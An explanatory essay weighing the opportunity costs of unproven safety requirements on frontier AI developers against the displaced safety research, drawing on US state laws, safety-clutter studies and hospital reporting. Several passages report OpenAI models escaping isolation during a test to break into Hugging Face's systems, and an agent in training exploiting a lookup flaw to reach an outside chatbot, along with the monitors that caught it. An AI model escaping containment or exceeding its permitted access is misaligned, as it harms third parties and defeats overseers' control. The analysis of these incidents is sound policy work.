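# Opportunity costs of imposing unproven safety practices on AI developers

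## What opportunity cost means for a safety requirement

The opportunity cost of using people, money or computing power in one way is the value of the best thing they would otherwise have been used for. An engineer who spends March documenting a safety test cannot spend that month inventing a better one. Governments have begun to impose safety practices on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many of these practices look sensible, but nobody has measured how much they reduce accidents or harm. A rule meant to make AI safer will make it less safe if it takes people away from work that would have reduced risk more.

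Compliance cost is easier to measure than opportunity cost. It is the time and money spent meeting a requirement, regardless of how they would otherwise have been used. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, divides it into administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, and substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product. The paper cites California's estimate that initial compliance with its consumer privacy act would cost about $55 billion, and another estimate that an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulatory tasks. An accountant can calculate figures like these from timesheets and invoices, but those records don't show what employees would have done instead.

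Suppose two developers each spend 500 hours setting up a system for reporting incidents. One hires a contractor, and its researchers carry on as before. The other gives the job to its only two engineers who know how to catch a model deceiving its overseers. The compliance cost is 500 hours for both companies, but the opportunity cost could be far larger for the second. Opportunity cost depends on what each company would have used the hours for without the requirement.

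The best use of a resource can differ from its counterfactual use, which is what the developer would have done with it without the rule. The best use of an engineer's month might be interpretability research (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior), while her manager was going to put her on a product launch. Textbook opportunity cost assumes that the firm would have picked the best option. The manager's actual plan matters more for judging how a rule affects safety, because that plan is what the rule displaces.

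The two costs can also move in opposite directions over time. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will make compliance cheaper by taking over many of its tasks, such as running evaluations and filing transparency reports. (They could not shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a model's release.) But if AI also makes researchers more productive, each hour they still spend on compliance will displace more research than it used to.

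### The basic comparison

Write *r* for the expected reduction in risk from a requirement, and *d* for the expected reduction in risk that the displaced work would have brought. The requirement improves safety only if

*r* > *d*.

So it isn't enough for a practice to do some good. It has to do more good than whatever it pushed aside.

The quantity *d* includes only the safety value of the displaced work. If the hours would have gone to an advertising campaign, *d* is roughly zero, and any real benefit from the requirement is a gain for safety. The company still loses something, and its customers may too, but *d* doesn't include those losses. *d* can also be negative, for example if the displaced work would have rushed a more capable model to release before anyone had tested it properly. In that case, a procedure with no safety benefit of its own could still improve safety by delaying the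 release.

A practice that might not work can still have expected value. Suppose a practice has a one-in-five chance of cutting some risk by 10 percent and otherwise does nothing. Its expected effect is a 2 percent cut, which is larger than the effect of a research project that would certainly have cut the same risk by 1 percent. Similarly, a research project that will probably fail can have a higher expected value than a practice everyone agrees is mildly useful, if the project's success would reduce the risk enough.

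*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* defines a regulation's opportunity cost to a firm as what the resources would have returned in their most productive use minus what they actually returned. That single figure works for money, but for safety it seems better to keep *r* and *d* separate because they call for different evidence. Estimating *r* means finding out whether a practice works, and estimating *d* means finding out what people at a particular company would otherwise have been doing.

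### What "unproven" means

An unproven practice is a safety practice that is plausible, meaning someone can explain how it would work, but has no measured effect on accidents or harm in the setting where someone requires it. A count of published policies or completed tests is not a measure of accidents or harm. The setting here is companies that build frontier models, so measurements from elsewhere don't qualify.

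A safety practice can be unproven without having been disproved. It is disproved when someone has looked for its effect, with a method capable of finding one, and found no effect or found harm. For the worst risks from AI, there may be no such method. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Assembly's rewritten text of the state's frontier AI law, defines a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such events are so rare that researchers would have almost nothing to count before and after a rule takes effect, so a practice could work well for ten years and still be unproven.

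Proof that a practice works in another industry does not settle whether it works for AI developers. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy. An accountant can check a ledger against a bank statement, but an auditor at an AI company has no equally settled test for whether a model is dangerous. Success in another industry is a reason to raise one's estimate of *r*, more so if the mechanism is the same, but the effect measured there can't be assumed to hold for AI developers.

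Some unproven requirements are partly a way to get the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents California's law as a way to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. On that view, a duty to report incidents could be worth imposing even with no proven effect on accidents, because the reports help people learn which other practices prevent them. That benefit belongs in *r*, though it is hard to quantify.

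### Who imposes the requirement

Some safety requirements come from statutes that carry penalties, and others come from customers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that transparency reports and risk assessments will become normal expectations in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, even for startups outside the law's scope. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* likewise tells businesses outside the act's scope that it may affect them through vendor diligence, the checks that buyers run on suppliers. Developers also set requirements for themselves. Before any of these laws existed, the leading developers had published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

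How long a bad requirement lasts depends partly on who imposed it. A developer can drop its own procedure if it decides the procedure is useless, and move the staff to other work. If a customer imposed the requirement, the developer can negotiate or give up the sale. A statute binds the developer until a legislature amends it or a court strikes it down.

In practice the categories run together. The state laws oblige a large developer to comply with the framework that it wrote itself, and under the New York State Assembly text a breach can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A voluntary promise thus becomes enforceable. It remains revisable, though: the developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. Dropping a useless procedure then costs a public explanation, which is much less than a change in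 the law. (The arrangement also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less in the first place.)

Enforcement is uneven as well. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A duty that nobody checks may displace little work and reduce little risk.

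### What developers must now do

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period up to June 2026. All nine include four duties: put a safety framework in place, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess a model's risks, and take measures against the risks found. Most also include a duty to report incidents. The nine differ on outside reviewers.

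California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Registration for large developers is open, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state disclosure filing and whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers that sign it use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for such models. Those duties have applied since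 August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

| | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used them |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional; the developer discloses how far it used them |
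| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed; duties start in 2027 and 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the Act's underlying duties apply | Varies with severity | External evaluators, with exceptions |

The heaviest state duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. The number of state duties could also fall. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, made public in June, that would override state AI laws for three years.

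### Which duties add work

Large developers were already doing much of what these laws require. According to the findings at the head of the New York State Assembly text, the major developers already voluntarily created, used and published frameworks. Brookings makes a similar point about California, and notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as largely matching its existing practice. There is a selection effect here. CSIS found that the bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed, including an earlier California bill that provided for shutting models down. The transparency report that a developer must publish with each new model need not be a new document either. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out that California accepts the information inside a system card, the technical description that developers commonly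 release alongside a model. New York and Illinois do the same.

If a developer already follows a practice in full, a law requiring it displaces almost no other work at first. But Brookings says only that companies "already claim to follow" these practices, and New York's legislators found that not every developer was publishing consistent and sufficient information. A company that fell short of its own policy will have to do new work, which may well be useful. Even a framework that requires no extra work today will have an opportunity cost once someone finds a better use for the people who maintain it, and by then the company may no longer be free to stop.

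The Illinois audit is the clearest addition to developers' work. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, the auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions, and reports on the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied. Company staff have to assemble those materials and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor certifies compliance with the statute's requirements, which is narrower than certifying that the models are safe.

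Incident reporting also adds work, although the definitions are strict enough that reports should be rare. In New York, for instance, theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. But because of the 72-hour deadline, a company needs people on hand who can decide quickly whether an event qualifies, even in a year when nothing does. All three states also require regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that a developer uses internally, by default every three months. New York also requires developers to file a registration statement and pay a share of the supervising office's running costs, and California requires an anonymous channel through which employees can raise concerns.

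These burdens largely overlap. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws substantially harmonized, so a company can use one framework for all of them, and a company that can meet a 72-hour deadline can also meet a 15-day one. Lawyers and compliance staff can do much of the remaining work, but risk assessments need people who understand the models, and these people's time has the most valuable other uses.

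### A fictional developer

Suppose a frontier developer has 100 safety staff and three major releases a year. A new rule requires a procedure that occupies five of those staff for four months per release. The procedure plausibly prevents accidents, but nobody has measured whether it does. The compliance cost in staff time is 60 staff-months a year. The opportunity cost can't be calculated from these figures, because it depends on whether the five would otherwise have spent that time looking for signs of deception in the next model or preparing demonstrations for the sales team, and on how easily the company could hire others to take their place.

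## The case against untested requirements, premise by premise

A critic who thinks the new procedure would make the fictional developer's models less safe has to establish four things about the 60 staff-months it takes each year:

1. People who can do this work are scarce during the relevant period, so the company can't simply add more of them.
2. The procedure takes up those people's time.
3. Without the procedure, they would have spent the time on useful safety work.
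4. That work would have reduced risk by more than the procedure does.

The same premises apply to money and computing power. Together they mean that *d*, the safety value of the displaced work, is greater than *r*, the risk reduction from the requirement. If any premise is false, the argument fails. A critic who is 70 percent confident of each, assuming the ones before it hold, should be about 24 percent confident of the conclusion.

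A premise can also be partly true. Suppose the company hires people to cover 20 of the 60 staff-months, and half of the remaining 40 would have gone into product work. The procedure then displaces 20 staff-months of safety work, a third of the staff time that compliance takes.

### Scarce staff, and what a rule takes from them

The scarcity of specialists depends on how much notice a developer gets. A developer that learns in June of a rule starting in July has to use the specialists it already employs, but with two years' notice it can recruit and train more. Illinois gave developers about eighteen months to prepare for its audits.

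OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had no notice in July 2026, when its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked one by one which jobs could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the new security standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs were still waiting at that point, which suggests that, for some weeks at least, the company couldn't fix the shortage by spending more money.

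AI agents may ease such shortages. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes internal figures that OpenAI released in September. By mid-August, agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. But over six months, a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. People who can tell when an agent has gone wrong may stay scarce even as agents do more of the other work.

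Legislators could also write rules that take effect only after the shortage ends. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers", which would bring a rule into force only when AI tools can do most of the compliance work. This would protect specialists' time, but it would also postpone whatever good the rule does. If dangerous models arrive before the compliance tools, the rule won't be in force yet.

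Even when specialists are scarce, a requirement may not take up their time if lawyers can do the work or the developer already follows the practice. Some requirements clearly do draw on scarce resources. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Required work can also be safety research. OpenAI's monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, which an interpretability researcher might well have chosen to build anyway. Counting the hours spent on such work only as compliance overstates how much safety work they displace.

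### Three uses of the same hours

Suppose the procedure really does need five scarce specialists. The case against it is strong only if they would otherwise have done safety research.

Suppose the five people assigned to the procedure would otherwise have developed a better method for detecting deception. Other developers could have used that method too, whereas the procedure covers only this company's models, so the loss could extend well beyond the company. If staff are interchangeable, a manager who must give up five people will close the project she values least, and the fair comparison is with the company's weakest safety project, not its best. But if only the deception team can carry out the procedure, she can't choose which project to lose.

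Now suppose the five would otherwise have made the next model more capable or prepared it for customers. The procedure then displaces no safety work, so *d* is zero or even negative.

There is one measured example of where displaced resources go, although it involves computer chips, which can switch tasks far more easily than people. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework and restricted work on it to more secure environments. Over the next week, The Next Web reports, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that the other models already had about three times as many chips as Astra-class models, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

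The restriction mostly moved computing power from one set of models to another. That looks like a failure if the aim was to slow OpenAI down, but moving work away from the model that caused the concern may still have been worthwhile. The figures don't show how much of the work on either set of models was safety research.

The remaining possibility is that the company has spare capacity or hires five more people. It then spends money but loses no safety work, apart from the time its existing staff spend training the new hires. But if the hires come from a university lab or a rival's safety team, that group loses research instead, and the company's own records won't show the loss. Hiring from outside the field displaces the least safety work.

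Managers partly decide which of these cases applies. When OpenAI moved its paused jobs into more secure environments, it prioritized work on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). A developer under more commercial pressure could have put product work first and still met the same security standard.

### When delay reduces risk

A requirement can delay a release even if it takes few hours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, explains how the company handles a model from training to public release. The company tightened its requirements after the July break-in, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. If the evidence of safety falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. It had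 already held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes that decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up.

How much a delay helps depends largely on what people do with the time. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a flaw in how OpenAI's systems looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, investigated the cause and added safeguards in two independent layers. The pause delayed capability work by eleven days and made it harder to give the models outside access by accident. If nobody had looked for the flaw, the same models would have resumed training eleven days later with the flaw still in place.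 A delay that developers don't use still gives outsiders more time to prepare, but that is a weaker benefit.

Delay can also reduce safety. Researchers who study how advanced models misbehave need access to those models, and a general pause stops their experiments too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is a brief period in which AI may give people defending computer systems an advantage over attackers. A rule that delays a good defensive tool leaves them less of that period in which to use it.

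Another objection is that slowing a careful developer helps a careless one. If the careful company is four months ahead, and a requirement that applies only to it delays its next model by six months, the careless company releases first. The world then gets the new capability four months later than it would have, from a company with weaker safeguards. That company may also win customers and money for its next model. With a one-year lead, the careful company could have absorbed the same delay and still released first.

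When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause shows a weakness of voluntary requirements, since a developer can relax its own when a rival is careless.

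The objection is strongest against rules that bind only some developers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants governments to turn voluntary commitments into widely mandated standards, enforced by auditors, agencies or international bodies. OpenAI also supports international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include auditing and a speed limit.

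Equal rules would remove much of the careless company's advantage, but perhaps not all of it, because a company that takes a procedure seriously might spend months on it while a rival just fills in the forms. It is also hard to know which company is careful. Any developer can claim to be, and OpenAI tightened its requirements after its own models had broken into someone else's systems.

### Lost products are a different cost

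Many critics of AI regulation use "opportunity cost" in another sense, to mean the products and discoveries that a rule prevents. As an example, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper on Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which found that the law drove about a third of available apps out of the Google Play store and cut consumers' benefit from the app market by about a third.

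Slower innovation is a real loss, but it is different from a loss of safety work, and evidence that a rule causes it doesn't show that the rule makes AI more dangerous. A six-month delay to a medical model could seriously harm patients and still lower the risk of a catastrophe. Anyone deciding whether to impose the rule should count both effects and judge how much medical progress a given reduction in risk is worth.

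### The displaced research is unproven too

The hardest premise to establish is that the displaced research would have reduced risk more than the required practice does. The critic objects that nobody has measured the practice's effect on accidents, but nobody has measured the effect of most interpretability research on accidents either. If the lack of measurement counts against the practice, it should also count against the research.

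Safety cases are a good example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard.

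The critic argues plausibly that a good safety case has to be written by someone who understands the model, that such people are scarce, and that many of them would otherwise be doing safety research. But nobody knows how often writing a safety case reveals a gap that leads a company to stop or change a training run. The practice could easily be worth more than a typical research project if this happened once in every ten runs, but it would waste the specialists' time if it never happened.

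Monitoring has somewhat better evidence behind it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes in the September incident. One detection shows that the system can work, but not how many similar events it has missed.

### Demanding evidence first

One response to this uncertainty is to demand evidence before imposing any requirements. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) defend evidence-based policy but define "evidence" broadly. They note that in medicine it has often meant randomized trials. They consider the science of evaluating AI too immature for that standard, so they also count simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with past technologies. Under their definition, a government can have evidence of a danger before anyone has been hurt.

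Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry more about how people use the demand for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to past debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. They think AI regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks.

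The California report also recommends policies that generate evidence, so neither side would make a government prove that incident reporting prevents accidents before requiring it. They disagree more about what to do by default while good evidence is missing. Casper and his co-authors fear that waiting will become a habit that suits the companies. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices can shape a technology for a long time. That is a reason both to act before bad practices set in and to worry that a useless requirement, once in place, will stay.

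Anyone who demands proof that a safety requirement works, but assumes that the research it displaces is valuable, will nearly always end up leaving developers alone. Requiring every plausible practice is the opposite mistake, because it ignores the other work people must give up to carry those practices out. It is fairer to apply one standard to claims about both benefits and opportunity costs. If a comparison with another industry is good enough to support imposing a safety procedure, a similar comparison should be good enough to support an estimate of its opportunity cost.

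### Learning from a requirement

Trying a practice can be worthwhile even when its expected benefit is smaller than that of the work it displaces. Suppose a practice has a one-in-five chance of removing ten units of risk a year and otherwise does nothing, while the work it displaces would have removed three. Its expected benefit is two units a year, so a permanent rule requiring it would reduce risk by one unit less a year on average, or five units less over five years.

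Now suppose that a reliable measurement after the first year shows whether the practice works, and the regulator drops it if it doesn't. The first year still loses one unit on average. Each of the next four years has a one-in-five chance of a seven-unit gain, which adds an average of 5.6 units over the four years. The trial therefore gains 4.6 units on average over five years. The practice, its chance of working and the displaced work are the same as before, so the improvement comes entirely from learning whether the practice works and acting on the answer.

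A regulator can learn whether a practice works only if some developers or some releases go without it. Differences between state laws might provide that comparison. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that states let Americans test and compare approaches before settling on a federal policy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Reason, replies that such experiments work only if their effects stay within the state: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". He is concerned about the cost to companies elsewhere, but spillover also weakens the evidence. The largest developers operate nationally, so Illinois's audit requirement will probably cover the same companies for which audits are optional in California, leaving few unaudited companies to compare them with.

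Somebody also has to measure an outcome that occurs often enough to count. Catastrophes are too rare, but escapes from isolation, the time taken to notice them, and the share of deliberately planted faults that a review catches could all work. Such measurements can show which part of a practice needs improvement. In OpenAI's September incident, a person began checking the alert three minutes after the system detected the problem, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it. OpenAI now has a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That control speeds up only the shutdown itself, so if most of the time went into deciding whether to stop, the company needs a faster way to decide.

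Finally, the rule needs to expire on a set date unless the results justify keeping it. Otherwise a regulator can collect evidence that a practice is useless and still leave it in force. OpenAI recommends "establishing consensus safeguards today, learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve", which leaves out the possibility that experience will show a safeguard to be worthless. If rules can only get stricter, a practice that fails its trial stays in force permanently.

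Putting every developer under the same rule stops a careless company from gaining an advantage, but it also removes the comparison group needed to show whether the rule works. A regulator could create one by varying the rule within companies, for example by drawing lots to decide which releases go through the extra procedure. If five developers each made three releases a year, each group would have seven or eight releases a year. That might be enough to compare how many planted faults the reviewers found, but it would be far too few to detect a difference in how often disasters happen.

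## What requirements take from specialist staff

A frontier developer can raise money within weeks, but it can't quickly hire five more people who can tell when a model is deceiving its overseers. Few people have that skill. Someone new to the field needs years of training in machine learning, then months with the company's own models and tools. In the short run, higher pay mostly moves experts from one employer to another.

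Timesheets also understate the loss. A researcher tracking down a fault in an experiment has to keep many details in her head at once. If she leaves for a half-hour compliance meeting, her timesheet records only the half hour. She also loses the time it takes to get back into the problem afterwards, and perhaps the hour before, when she didn't want to start anything difficult. Colleagues who need her approval before they can continue lose time too.

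### The number of specialists

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on governance and other non-technical safety work. He listed the organizations in the field and added up his estimates of how many people at each worked on safety. The total is rough because large companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams and people disagree about what counts as safety research. He estimated that there were about 300 technical staff in 2022. If that number has kept growing at the same pace, it is now nearly 800.

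The fictional developer's procedure takes 60 staff-months a year, or five full-time people, less than 1 percent of the field. If ten developers had to follow the same procedure and none hired from outside the field, it would occupy 50 people, or about 6 percent. The shortage could be much worse inside a single company, where perhaps only two people can run a particular test.

### How safety procedures pile up

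Some of the time specialists spend on requirements may go to safety clutter, meaning procedures, documents and roles that an organization keeps in the name of safety but that don't make its operations safer. Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker introduced the term in a 2018 paper. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarizes the three mechanisms described in that paper.

Duplication means doing several similar activities for the same purpose, such as when a developer rewrites one risk assessment in three formats for three states. Generalization means applying a rule outside the setting it suits. An office worker might have to follow a protocol written for dangerous field work, or a developer might put a small transcription model through a review designed for its most capable systems. Over-specification means making a simple practice elaborate, so that a ten-minute conversation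 about what could go wrong in a training run becomes a twenty-page template.

Rae and his co-authors also explain why clutter stays. Adding a procedure is easier than removing one, and accidents and outside pressure keep prompting organizations to add more, while they rarely review what they already have. Fear of blame probably explains much of this. A manager who adds a check after an accident can show that she responded. If she removes a check, few people will notice the hours she saved, and if an accident follows, people may blame her even if the check would have made no difference.

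OpenAI's tighter requirements after the July break-in fit the theory that incidents lead to new procedures, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the company found real weaknesses and fixed them. Nobody can tell which new procedures are clutter without looking at what each one does.

In a study published in June 2026, Raheemy and colleagues examined safety clutter in practice. They held three focus groups, each about seven hours long, with 29 construction safety professionals. One researcher also spent roughly 200 hours on 11 building sites in the United States, following crews through whole shifts and asking 26 people about the safety tasks they were doing.

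Their main conclusion is that clutter usually lies in how people carry out an activity, and seldom in the activity as a whole. For example, one work permit needed signatures from four departments, although only one had relevant oversight. Dropping the other three signatures would save time and keep the useful part of the permit. The researchers sorted such features into 11 types within four families.

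| Family | Types | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | A crew that sat through three meetings from 6:25 and started work at 9:25 |
| Irrelevant | Misguided, misplaced, dead-end | A dozen near-miss reports a week, too many for the recipient to read |
| Inaccessible | Unreachable, noisy, buried | Lessons from past incidents, stored in quarterly files that are very hard to search |
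| Invalid | Incorrect, obsolete | Training for tasks that the job no longer includes |

An organization can fix the first three families of clutter by changing how it does the activity. Invalid clutter wastes time however well people do it, because it rests on a false assumption or on conditions that no longer exist.

The dead-end type is probably the easiest to look for at AI companies, starting with the regular summaries of internal risk assessments that the state laws require. These summaries may be worth the specialists' time if officials read them and sometimes ask questions or act, but they accomplish very little if nobody reads them.

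The study records what practitioners regard as useless and doesn't measure whether any activity prevents injuries. People can easily misjudge a precaution against a rare accident because it appears to do nothing on almost any given day. An AI researcher who finds a safety review tedious may be right that it's useless, but her boredom is weak evidence for that. The researchers also chose sites and participants for variety, so their results don't show how common clutter is.

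Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies. One contractor dealt with four or five external auditors in a year, each with a different view of what its safety system should contain, so its staff kept rewriting the system. A frontier developer could face a similar problem if its Illinois auditor, European evaluators and large customers want different evidence. Another interviewee described safety plans that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Nobody read them, so employers added a short card for workers to fill in on site.

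### A trial of taking the cards away

Lim and colleagues warn that removing supposed clutter might remove something that protects people, and that hardly anyone has tested whether it does. Havinga, Shire and Rae had tested this for one common practice, the "Take 5", in *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022). A Take 5 is a card on which a worker ticks off generic precautions and writes down hazards and controls just before starting a job.

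The trial took place on an Australian construction project with about 80 workers, 30 to 40 of whom were on site each day. For three months the researchers observed normal practice. Workers handed in about 100 cards a month, although company policy, read strictly, required more than 2,000. Site managers then enforced the cards for two weeks, made them optional, banned them, and made them optional again. Workers completed an average of 101 cards a day under enforcement and about 9 to 11 a day in the optional periods. Managers reported that workers completed none during the ban, although a researcher saw two exceptions.

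The researchers never saw a worker change plans after filling in a card, as some should have if the cards improved planning. They did see workers change plans after looking at the site, for instance by going back to the workshop for a different tool. Most workers filled in their cards in advance, often several at once, and one offered to "do one blind" as a demonstration.

The researchers also counted signs of attentiveness, such as testing equipment or watching out for a colleague, and sorted the counts into five bands. For all four subcontractors, every behavior fell into the same band when managers enforced the cards as when they banned them. But the bands are coarse, and the top one covers every count above 50, so a fall from 200 sightings to 60 wouldn't show up. The trial also didn't compare accident rates, and it was too short to test whether the cards teach newcomers anything. The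 trial is good evidence that the cards didn't change plans on this site, but weaker evidence that they didn't affect attention.

Even at five minutes each, 101 cards take more than eight hours, so the site was spending roughly one worker's shift on them every day. Some people were much slower, and one older worker took up to half an hour on a card, partly because he kept switching between it and his colleagues, who had to wait for him.

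Asking staff whether the cards worked would have given a misleading answer. Many thought the cards were useful for other people, either beginners or those doing riskier jobs such as work in confined spaces. But the people doing those riskier jobs didn't find the cards useful either, and experienced workers said they had learned from mentors.

Workers did value the Take 5 cards as protection against blame. During the ban, one crew filled them in anyway before a risky and unfamiliar job, to "cover their ass". In a separate trial that cut the number of written permits, site managers told workers to put more effort into their cards. So when an AI developer drops a useless form, some of the time saved may go into other paperwork rather than research.

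The result doesn't carry over directly to the risk assessments that AI developers must make. Workers filling in a Take 5 card had to say whether they had the right protective equipment, but the card didn't specify what that was, so it could only remind them of what they already knew. A good test of a model, however, can reveal something nobody knew. Developers also assess major models a few times a year, whereas construction workers may fill in several cards a day. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a generic form that researchers tick before every experiment.

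The method applies to AI developers better than the result does. A developer could record its release plan before and after each safety review to see how often the review changes the plan. It could also check how much of each risk report its staff had copied from the previous one. Some copying is reasonable because some risks stay the same, but a report that never changes and never alters a decision probably isn't worth a week of an expert's time.

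### The hours behind a hospital's reports

Hospitals provide one of the most detailed counts of the staff time that reporting takes. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, estimates the hours and personnel costs of reporting at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, based on interviews with the staff involved about their work in 2018. The hospital reported 162 quality measures, 101 of them on patient safety. Preparing and reporting the data took an estimated 108,478 hours that year.

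That is about 670 hours for each measure, and in total the full-time work of about 52 people. Healthcare Innovation's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Quantify Cost of Hospital Quality Metrics* puts the personnel cost at about $5.0 million, plus $0.6 million in vendor fees. The hospital doesn't seem unusual. *Healthcare-associated infections and conditions in the era of digital measurement* cites preliminary survey results from 20 health systems, each of which used the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time employees on measurement.

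These compliance costs exclude the time staff spent designing and carrying out improvements to care. The study valued the reporting staff's time at about $46 an hour on average. For an AI safety researcher, pay could be a poor measure of the loss, because the value of one more hour of a scarce person's time (its shadow price) can be far higher than her hourly pay.

The count also doesn't show that the reporting was wasteful. *American College of Surgeons Operative Standards and Breast Cancer Outcomes* argues from the Hopkins figures that hospitals should take on more reporting only when strong evidence shows it improves patients' outcomes. That is a reasonable way to limit a large burden, but the size of the burden doesn't determine whether a given measure is worthwhile. If one of the 162 measures led the hospital to prevent several deaths a year, it would be well worth spending 670 hours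 on it.

An AI developer is unlikely to need 108,478 hours, because the state laws impose far fewer than 162 separate measures. The more useful finding for legislators is that the format of a requirement affects how much staff time it takes. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study at Johns Hopkins Suggests Quality Improvement of Hospital Quality Metrics* (2023) reports that staff spent most of the resources on measures drawn from insurance claims or patients' charts, while electronic measures took far fewer hours. Similarly, if a state accepts a system card as a transparency report, a developer's staff don't have to write a second document.

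### The four-hour antibiotic rule

A deadline can distort experts' judgment as well as take up their time. In 2003, the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended giving antibiotics within four hours to hospital patients who had caught pneumonia outside the hospital. A national program began publishing hospitals' scores on this measure, and some insurers tied payments to it. In *Time to Antibiotics*, a statement for the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, Pines (2009) called the validity of the data supporting the deadline inconsistent.

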